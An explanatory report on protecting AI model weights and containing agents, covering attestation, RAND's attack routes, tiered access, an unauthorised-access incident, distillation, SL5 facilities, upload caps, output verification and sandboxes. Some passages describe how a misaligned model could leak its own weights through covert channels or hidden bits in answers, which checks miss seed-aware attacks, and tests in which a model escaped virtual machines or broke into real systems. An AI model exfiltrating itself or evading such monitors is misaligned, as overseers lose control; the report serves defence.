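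Confidential computing protects the weights in use. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. Before this environment receives the key to the weights, it has to show what software it is running:

1. The server starts, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. A key service, which holds the key to the weights, sends a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
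3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Engineers call this signed report an attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the service sends the key in a form that only this environment can open.
6. The environment decrypts the weights in protected memory and returns only the model's answers.

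RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, with stricter conditions. The environment must generate the key itself and store it nowhere else. It may run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights or the key. These conditions remove the outside key service as a target, but a developer with thousands of servers then needs another safe way to move weights between them.

An attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is free of flaws, so an attacker who finds a bug in the approved program may still get the weights out. The developer also has to remove old versions from the list of approved software, or an attacker could start a server with a version that has a known bug. An insider who can add entries to the list could approve a malicious program, so changes to it need two-party authorisation too.

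Attestation also relies on the chip and its manufacturer. An attacker who extracted the chip's secret could sign false reports. RAND requires protection against physical attacks, but when its report was published in 2024, confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that run most large models, did not provide it. Even intact hardware may leak information through its timing or power use. An attested server will also respond to anyone who logs in to a valid account, including a thief with a stolen password.

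Encryption and attestation both depend on their underlying mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not identify the algorithms, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, and the companies recommend moving to those standards.

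Those standards replace public-key algorithms, which computers use to agree on keys and sign data, so the weaknesses are probably in those algorithms. If so, weight transfers and attestation signatures are at more risk than files on a disk, because storage systems mostly encrypt files with AES, a cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Anthropic's researchers found a new attack on AES in July 2026, but it works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). A public-key weakness could still expose stored files if a public-key algorithm protects the AES key.

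An attacker can also record an encrypted transfer now and decrypt it later. Upgrading the system afterwards does not protect the recording, so the links that carry weights should be upgraded early. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. For copies held by cloud partners, the timing depends on the partners' schedules. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all run cloud services, endorsed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

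### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's list of 38 attack routes, sorted into nine categories, is useful for checking whether a set of controls leaves a gap. The last column gives examples of defences relevant to each category, none of which is enough alone.

| Category | Routes | Example | Relevant control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | Fast updates; a list of permitted programs |
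| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | Physical security keys; two-party authorisation |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a hidden backdoor in an encryption product | Independent layers of defence |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | The weight inventory |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training a copy on the model's answers | Limits on queries; monitoring |
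| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off | Physical isolation |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | Guards and locks |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a supplier's software | Security reviews of suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Narrow interfaces; two-party authorisation |

The counts measure how varied the routes are, not how likely each one is. Physical access has the most routes, but its seven include armed break-in and military takeover, which few attackers could attempt. Stolen passwords make up a smaller share of the list, but ordinary criminals can use them. RAND's main conclusion is that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, even excellent encryption does not stop an employee who is allowed to decrypt the weights from stealing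 them.

A breach can also start on an employee's personal computer. The attack on LastPass, a password manager, began there with a flaw in media software, more than two years after a fix became available. Spies can also recruit employees without revealing that they are spies. RAND describes how an attacker could claim to share the employee's political aims, or offer money for trying out a new product. Colleagues may notice worrying behaviour. According to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had seen such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

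### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and later changes

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. The security side involved more than 100 new controls. Besides two-party authorisation and early limits on outgoing data, the company described these measures:

- Employees' computers run only approved programs, and separate software watches for signs of an attack.
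- Some changes to code that affects the weights or security systems need extra reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps to review routine changes.
- Staff have access according to their role, with physical security keys and sessions that expire.
- Central logs feed automatic alerts, and decoy files or systems help to reveal intruders.
- Outside specialists test the defences, and 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks.

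Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted attacks by states. A "basic" insider is someone who has no access to systems that process the weights. Employees who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard does not cover, although the two-party rule makes theft harder for them. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of its controls still had exceptions and bypasses, which it planned to reduce.

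Anthropic has since worked on stronger isolation. In May 2026, it reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity, though these did not include matching physical security. It had also begun putting the necessary controls into use and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future."

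Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a response came from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all internal traffic between its models and other systems, which revealed one rare and harmless error. Verifying responses protects against tampering more than theft, since a thief who only copies the weights leaves the responses unchanged. The company aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to complete most of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic can revise these goals, but according to GovAI, the company believes missing them would reflect poorly on it.

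### Access to the model without the weights

A developer also has to decide who may use a model that stays on its servers. It can apply fewer restrictions for users it trusts more. Under ASL-3, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that check requests and responses, to block help with biological weapons. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from some of these blocks. Anthropic vets them manually, looking at their organisation's legitimacy, security practices and record of following the rules. It keeps monitoring researchers after exempting them and can restore the blocks.

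By 2026 the leading companies were also using this approach for hacking skills. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and sells Fable 5 more widely. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block more. A thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

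Outside evaluators need unusual access because testing a model's full abilities requires removing its usual safeguards. They can do much of this work through an account on the developer's servers. Those who study the model's internals can use an isolated environment that the developer controls, which avoids creating a copy of the model elsewhere. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders usually get. Evaluator access also carries risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models without cyber safeguards broke into real systems from a misconfigured third-party test environment.

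Governments can restrict access too. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Such a rule controls where the weights may go, but a government that wants to control who uses a model through an API depends on the developer to check identities. An internet address is weak evidence of where a user is, since the user can connect through another country or buy access from a reseller.

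### How unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview

Restricted access to a model can fail while its weights stay secure. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to more than 40 companies, which were to use it to find and fix software flaws. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that outsiders gained access the same day through a third-party vendor's environment.

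According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the users belonged to a private Discord chat, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used that person's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group used the model regularly but reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told reporters that it had no sign of activity beyond the vendor's environment (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

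Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes what is probably the same case. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

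Vetting 40 companies did not help here because the users came in through a contractor. A plan for restricted access has to cover every contractor, test platform and supplier that can reach the model. A hard-to-guess location is also poor protection, since a leak can reveal how a company names its systems. The server should check on every request whether the key may use the requested model. RAND's baseline controls include a separate key for each application, with only the access that application needs. Such a key would have been little help in reaching Mythos Preview unless the flaw also let the contractors change the key's permissions.

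Anthropic could close the route, but it could not take back the answers that the users had already received.

### Copying a model through its answers

Those answers can be used to copy a model. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. The student learns many of the teacher's skills without anyone needing access to the teacher's weights. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distillation is an attack when an outsider does it without permission.

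The training works word by word. If the teacher's interface returns only text, the student learns to give a high probability to each word in that text. Some interfaces also return the teacher's probabilities for other words. Training can then minimise the sum of −p × log(q) over the possible next words, where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The student learns more from each answer this way because the probabilities also show which alternatives were plausible.

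Distillation can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. The attacker also needs computing power and a reasonably capable student model to start from, and the student may be weak at anything the collected answers did not cover. RAND cites Orca, a model trained on GPT-4's explanations, as an example. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to work out the actual weights. In 2024, researchers used model extraction to recover part of a production language model.

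A company that sells a model's answers cannot avoid giving an attacker some training data. The usual defence is to limit how many queries each account can send and to look for unusual patterns. But an attacker with a thousand accounts can collect a million answers in a day by sending 1,000 prompts from each, and each account may look like a busy customer. RAND therefore recommends looking at activity across all users as well as within each account. Developers can also withhold the model's word probabilities or change answers slightly at random, though this makes the service less useful to honest customers. RAND considers these AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

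Tiered access helps keep the most dangerous skills out of a distilled copy. A student model trained on Fable 5's outputs sees few detailed answers on the subjects Fable 5's classifiers block, but one trained on an unfiltered model's outputs could learn those subjects too. An unfiltered account therefore needs closer supervision than an ordinary one, with a lower query limit and a named person responsible for it.

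## Building the facility that holds the weights

Passwords, approvals and encryption give limited protection against an attacker who can tap a data centre's cables, tamper with its chips or get a job on its maintenance staff. At SL5, the level meant to protect against top-priority operations by the most capable states, the building also has to protect the weights. The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, describes such a building. The Task Force is a non-profit project that consults security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

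The main example is a company whose models can do nearly all of its AI research. Such a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make it easier to cut that model off from the public.

### Zones and weight enclaves

The standard divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones contain every machine that can reach protected information over a network, including staff workstations. Black Zones have no network path to that information, even if they are in the same building. The machines in the Red Zones form the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network.

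The weight enclaves are isolated parts of the SL5 Network that hold the systems used to train the model, answer prompts or study the model's internals. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send prompts in and get answers back, but they cannot type commands inside an enclave, because it runs only tested and signed code. Code that the models write for their own experiments runs outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges, so a malicious program written by a model would not run next to the weights.

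The construction rules come from the US government's standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous, soundproofed barrier with no windows, unless safety codes require them. Pipes and air ducts must not leave gaps in the barrier. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, so all equipment must be wired. Motion sensors cover the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

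Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another inside. The standard sorts employees into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, must be escorted continuously and have their actions logged. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The company rescreens people at the highest level every 13 months, using interviews with references and a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances.

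These rules make routine maintenance slow. People leaving the building are still a risk, because a thumb-sized device can hold a terabyte. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch each other. A metal detector could miss a storage device made of other materials.

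### Shielding, encryptors and physical media

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and draws varying amounts of power. A spy with sensitive instruments can sometimes use these signals to work out what a machine is processing. Governments call the protection against such leaks TEMPEST. Under the draft standard, metal shielding around each Red Zone blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment hides changes in electricity use.

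Machines that process the weights also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The racks are a second barrier if the room's shielding has a gap. They also limit a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might send a radio signal by varying its own computing load.

A company with several sites can connect its SL5 Networks over long-distance lines. At each end, the traffic has to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that an attacker who knows a flaw in one device still has to break the other. The second device adds little protection if both use the same weak algorithm, so the company also has to check which algorithms they use, especially after the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. The draft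 requires hardened, alarmed conduits for cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. US rules for secure rooms require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. If staff need to move more data than an enclave's outgoing limit allows, they have to carry it on encrypted physical media. A courier who takes 12 hours to deliver a one-terabyte drive moves an average of 23 megabytes a second, far more than the network limits discussed below allow. The drives therefore need at least as much protection as the network, and the decryption key should travel separately.

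### What an air gap costs

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world. This removes the easiest route for a remote attacker, but people still have to bring in training data, software and replacement parts, any of which could carry an attack. Under the draft standard, outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools screen it and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are unreliable against skilled attackers.

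Training is harder across more than one site. Machines in a large training run normally combine their results every few seconds, which is impossible if a courier has to carry the results between sites. One speculative alternative in the draft is a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. If this does not work, the company has to fit each training run into one facility and find enough electricity for it there.

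Serving customers conflicts with an air gap more directly, because every answer has to leave the building. Large services also keep copies of a model in many places. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, argues that the company ships protected Claude weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. At SL5, each site would need the same walls, guards and vetted staff. A company could instead keep its newest model inside the secure facility for research and sell an older one from ordinary data centres, but it would lose the income from selling the newest one.

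Even a system with no network connection can leak data through radio waves, heat or sound. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys such leaks to help check whether countries keep to an agreement on the use of AI chips. Inspectors could place monitoring devices on a data centre's cables, but these would help only if they caught almost all communication with the chips. A limit on outgoing data has the same weakness, since it covers only the routes its designers found.

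### What to plan years ahead

The first version of the standard mostly covers parts that take years to obtain. The draft leaves questions open about each of them.

| Part | Why it needs an early start | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Shielding and sealed walls are hard to add later | How much shielding the racks need, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building |
| AI chips | Manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise the design | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
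| Staff | The company has to set up vetting, monitoring and legal support | Whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help |
| Links between sites | The answer determines where the company can build and train | Whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state |
| Screening of outside data | Reliable detection needs research breakthroughs | Whether those breakthroughs will come |

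Chips are the part of the facility that an AI company controls least. The enclave design depends on confidential computing, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Manufacturers also generally do not promise security against physical attack. An AI company cannot change a chip's design once the chip is on sale.

The draft also leaves open who should certify the finished building. It currently gives the job to the company's own security chief or site manager, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any real assurance compared with government approval. An executive under pressure to start a training run has a reason to overlook a defect. The draft does not yet specify how much data may leave an enclave, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the threat.

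### How long it takes to copy the weights

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A password can leave a building in one short message, but a large model needs hours or days even on a fast connection. The draft standard uses this by requiring hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The minimum time to copy the weights is:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

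A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or one million megabytes. At one megabyte a second, copying the weights out would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The main objection is that a commercial service needs a higher limit. If 10,000 users each receive 50 tokens a second, and each token takes four bytes, their answers use two megabytes a second. An attacker who controlled all of that output could send a terabyte in about 5.8 days. Actual services are much larger. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by Rinberg, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day. A limit that allowed this much output would protect a one-terabyte model for about one day.

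Customers would soon notice if an attacker replaced every answer with stolen data, so the attacker could instead use the spare capacity that the service needs for busy periods. If answers average two megabytes a second and outbound traffic is capped at three, the attacker can send out one megabyte a second and copy a terabyte of weights in 11.6 days.

The attacker can also shrink the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about 1.15 bits per parameter. They then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. The model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a slow and expensive repair after the theft.

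If the same method worked on the trillion-parameter model, its weights would shrink to about 144 gigabytes and take 1.7 days to exfiltrate at one megabyte per second. Nobody has shown this for a model of that size, although Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress. Anyone setting a limit should therefore use the size of the smallest useful copy in the formula, which may be much smaller than the file on the server.

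### Separate limits and smaller outputs

A company can give each kind of traffic its own line and cap. Answers to customers may need megabytes a second, but an administrator typing commands might need only a kilobyte a second, and a terabyte would take almost 32 years to leave at that rate. Prompts and training data can enter over cables that physically carry data in only one direction. Redwood Research suggests a middle data centre for the company's researchers, with a limit on what leaves it, so that they can use the model heavily without sending everything to the outside world.

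Separate limits also help when a company has several sites. If ten sites each have a cap of 0.2 megabytes a second, an attacker who controls one site needs 58 days to copy a terabyte of weights, while one who controls all ten can copy a different tenth from each and finish in 5.8 days. The company can make this harder by regularly rearranging the numbers in each copy without changing what the model does. Pieces taken from different sites, or on different days, would then not fit together unless the attacker worked out how to match them.

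Smaller outputs allow a lower cap on the customers' line. The company can discard rejected drafts and keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave. It can also compress the answers using a weaker model whose theft would do little harm. One copy of the weak model runs inside the enclave and another runs outside. Both predict the next token of the answer, and the inner system sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token to which the weak model assigns a very high probability takes up almost no space.

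Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this method on real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose weak model reduced the text to about 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects reduced it to about 9%. At 9%, the users in the example would need 0.18 megabytes a second instead of two. An uncompressed terabyte would take 64 days to leave at that rate.

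They also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to correct its own work, so only ten bits leave the protected area. On the easier sets of problems, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but a larger model could solve. On harder sets, it solved 7% to 38%. Some of this improvement came from the small model rechecking its work. The method is too unreliable for a commercial service.

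Compression is unlikely to make a permanent limit possible for a popular model. Rinberg's estimate of a terabyte a day is 365 terabytes a year, so a company would have to compress its answers more than 365-fold to keep a year's output smaller than a one-terabyte model. For most services, the cap gives defenders time to notice a theft and stop it.

### Checking that outputs are genuine

A compromised server can also hide data in normal-looking answers. Where a model could reasonably write either "big" or "large", for instance, the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking the answers on a second server that the attacker does not control:

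1. The system that handles customers' requests records each prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
2. The second server secretly picks a random sample of these records.
3. It runs the same model over each prompt and answer, and uses the seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. It flags tokens that differ from the expected ones and are unlikely to result from normal computing errors.

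This check takes less computation than generating the answer again, because the second server can process all the tokens at once. But even servers that haven't been compromised sometimes produce different tokens. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens, and an attacker can hide data at those positions. If the checker would accept k different tokens at one position, the attacker can send at most log₂(k) bits there, or one bit when k is 2.

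For one 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the check would leave an attacker less than 0.5% of the output's capacity. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The table applies this 200-fold reduction to the example with 10,000 users and adds the times for compressed weights.

| Outgoing data that an attacker can use | Full weights (1 terabyte) | Compressed weights (144 gigabytes) |
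|---|---|---|
| All answers, 2 megabytes a second | 5.8 days | 20 hours |
| All answers after compression to 9%, 0.18 megabytes a second | 64 days | 9 days |
| Uncompressed answers with output checks, 0.01 megabytes a second | 3.2 years | 166 days |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes the company can turn suspicious tokens into reliable alarms. The 2025 paper left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token in the most dangerous category. The rule missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed and raised false alarms on nearly every set of 250 honest answers.

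Their replacement test keeps a running score for the whole stream of answers. The score rises when mismatches are more frequent than on honest traffic, especially where the expected token won by a clear margin. They set the threshold so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and server software resemble those used to set up the test. On four models, the test caught every attack by a server without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

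A server that knows the seed can hide its changes better, because it can restrict them to near-ties. On one model, the new test missed an attack that sent about 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers. At that rate, the 10,000 users' answers would take almost 17 years to carry a terabyte. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt it. Neither a bandwidth cap nor output checks will protect something so small, so keys need hardware that never releases them to the server.

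Output checks also depend on an honest second server, complete logs and the absence of hidden routes such as the timing of messages.

### Why a cap works against people and models

Under a bandwidth cap, the time it takes to copy the weights depends only on the amount of data and the rate. The same limit applies to a thief with an administrator's password and to a model that has found a zero-day in the server's software, as long as the servers cannot change the cap. Redwood Research recommends cables that physically cannot carry data faster than the cap, along with several independent devices that measure how much data leaves. Any change to this equipment should require two people on site.

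The extra time helps only if someone is looking for the theft. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a theft goes undetected as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days the theft takes. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each day, a theft that takes 100 days has a 0.6% chance of going undetected. If the attacker compresses the weights 16-fold and finishes in about six days, that chance rises to 73%. A company can improve its odds by lowering the cap or investigating unusual traffic faster.

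Output checks are designed to detect a server that has changed the model's answers, so they work less well against a misaligned model, which could hide data in answers it really did generate. The second server would reproduce the same tokens and find nothing wrong. To leak its weights this way, the model would first have to get them into its input, since it does not normally see them, and the logs should show this. The cap would still limit how fast the data could leave.

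A very slow leak may also be less useful to a thief than to a model. If a thief needs several years to copy the weights, better models may be widely available by the time the copy is complete. A model that was trying to escape human control might still benefit from an old copy of itself.

A cap on outgoing data does not stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre, or an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic introduced its early limits on outgoing data for the narrower purpose of preventing theft of its full weights.

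### Is SL5 worth the cost?

According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, no existing facility can make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a leading state's top-priority operations. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on weight security, estimates that full-scale Security Level 5 (SL5) facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and run them with private partners, much like its national laboratories. The government would first build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. The pilot sites could also take in a model found to be dangerous only after training.

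Nevo argues for public money because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. Governments could also provide things that companies cannot buy, such as security clearances and encryption devices reserved for government work.

Critics can object that isolated networks and strict control of suppliers would slow research so much that a company might adopt weaker measures and still call them SL5. Self-certification would make this easier. Others doubt that the full set of measures would stop a determined state, and RAND's experts disagreed about this. The draft standard leaves this question open because nobody has yet built and attacked a complete SL5 facility.

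Timing is another problem. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They also cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, says SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. The models that most need such a building would then exist before it was ready.

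Nevo and the task force therefore recommend preparing now and deciding later whether to use the strictest measures. Nevo argues that this preparation does not have to slow AI progress. His claim is plausible for research, chip design and pilot sites, which would also improve security below SL5. It is less convincing for a full data centre, because a company can switch to SL5 within six months only if it has already paid for the building and filled it with suitable chips.

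Limits on outgoing data are a cheaper place to start. In 2024, a researcher at Redwood Research guessed that there was about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force a thief to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that serious work on compression and upload limits would provide a useful defence even if they didn't guarantee this. He noted that he was not a security expert. A company can improve on these guesses by measuring how much data each model sends out and comparing that with the size of the smallest useful copy of its weights.

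## Isolating an agent's code and network connections

Most agents run outside any weight enclave, on a developer's laptop or a rented server, so outbound containment has to protect the files, passwords and network connections that machine can reach. An operator starts by isolating the code the agent runs, then limits the files it can open, keeps credentials away from it and controls what leaves the machine.

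In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's own contacts and university forums, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

### Four ways to isolate code

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and network connections. Programs make requests to the kernel, called system calls, to use these. The main types of sandbox differ in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

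| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and often most of the file system | Very low | Everything the user can reach, or the whole machine if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | Low | The host and the other containers on it |
| Container with gVisor | A small set of kernel functions, reached indirectly | Almost none for calculation, high for some file work | Whatever the sandbox can already access; the host only if a second flaw exists |
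| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, simulated devices and physical hardware | Extra memory and start-up time | The host and the other virtual machines on it |

A process sandbox is the lightest option. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, and the host's kernel refuses requests that break the rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The weakness is that the commands still send their system calls to the same kernel that enforces the rules. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox developed at Google, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Mistakes in the sandbox's set-up are another weakness. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), versions of Claude Code before 2.1.2 had a flaw that let code leave the sandbox and run with all of Claude Code's privileges.

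A process sandbox may also cover less than its user expects. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that read and edit files run outside it, under separate permission rules. MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared protocol, also run outside it. Anthropic offers a separate package that sandboxes the whole agent, and recommends this or something stronger for unattended work. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* adds that if the built-in sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should change this default so that commands fail instead.

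Containers give a group of programs their own view of the file system, the network and the other programs on the machine, and cap their memory and processor use. An administrator can remove a container's network access, make its files read-only and block system calls the container does not need. Docker, the most common container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default. But containers share the host's kernel, which became a practical problem in spring 2026, when researchers disclosed two serious Linux kernel flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. InfoQ (2026) reports that clusters shared by several customers were among the systems most exposed to Copy Fail. Daytona (2026), a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, tested a kernel flaw against its own servers in April. It found that one customer's sandbox could have corrupted cached files visible to another customer's, although it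 saw no escape to the host.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is a rewrite of Linux's functions in Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. When the agent's code makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts it and does the work itself. If it needs help from the host, it makes its own, much more limited request and never passes the original one through. An attacker who wants to reach the host would therefore need a flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

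The slowdown depends on the work. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* estimates almost no slowdown for pure calculation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 for programs that constantly open and close files, as a large software build may. For an agent that mostly waits for its model, the delay hardly matters. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a description of agents in a healthcare setting, measured 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Some programs will not run because they need a Linux function that the Sentry lacks.

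A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. An agent that takes full control of this kernel must still get through the hypervisor or a simulated device, such as a network card or display, to reach the host. Each device adds code that might contain a flaw. Firecracker, a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), reduces that code by creating microVMs, which have very few devices. The devices AWS lists are a network device, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. A microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds. However, Firecracker doesn't support GPUs, so it is unsuitable for agents that need to train models inside the sandbox.

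Start-up time adds up only when a job needs many separate sandboxes. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter process sandbox, gives the example of a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. A thousand such scripts run one after another would take 50 seconds without a sandbox and 175 seconds if each started a new microVM. If they shared one microVM, the extra time would be negligible, but a script that corrupted the microVM would affect the scripts after it.

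### Choosing among them

The choice between gVisor and a microVM is less clear than the choice between either of them and an ordinary container. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer quoted by The Stack, argued in July 2026 that microVMs were the best choice for untrusted code from agents, because an attacker who took over the guest would still have to break the hypervisor or its devices. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes this kind of argument, saying that hardware virtualisation alone does not make a system safer because the code that simulates devices can be more complex than a system call.

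Both arguments are about how much code an attacker can reach, and recent failures support them. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (July 2026) reported a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, that let a guest take over its host. The security company Trail of Bits tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). The model escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine three times but failed to escape from Firecracker, though it might have succeeded with more time. The result favours a minimal virtual machine over an ordinary one, but it doesn't settle the choice between Firecracker and gVisor because the test did not include gVisor.

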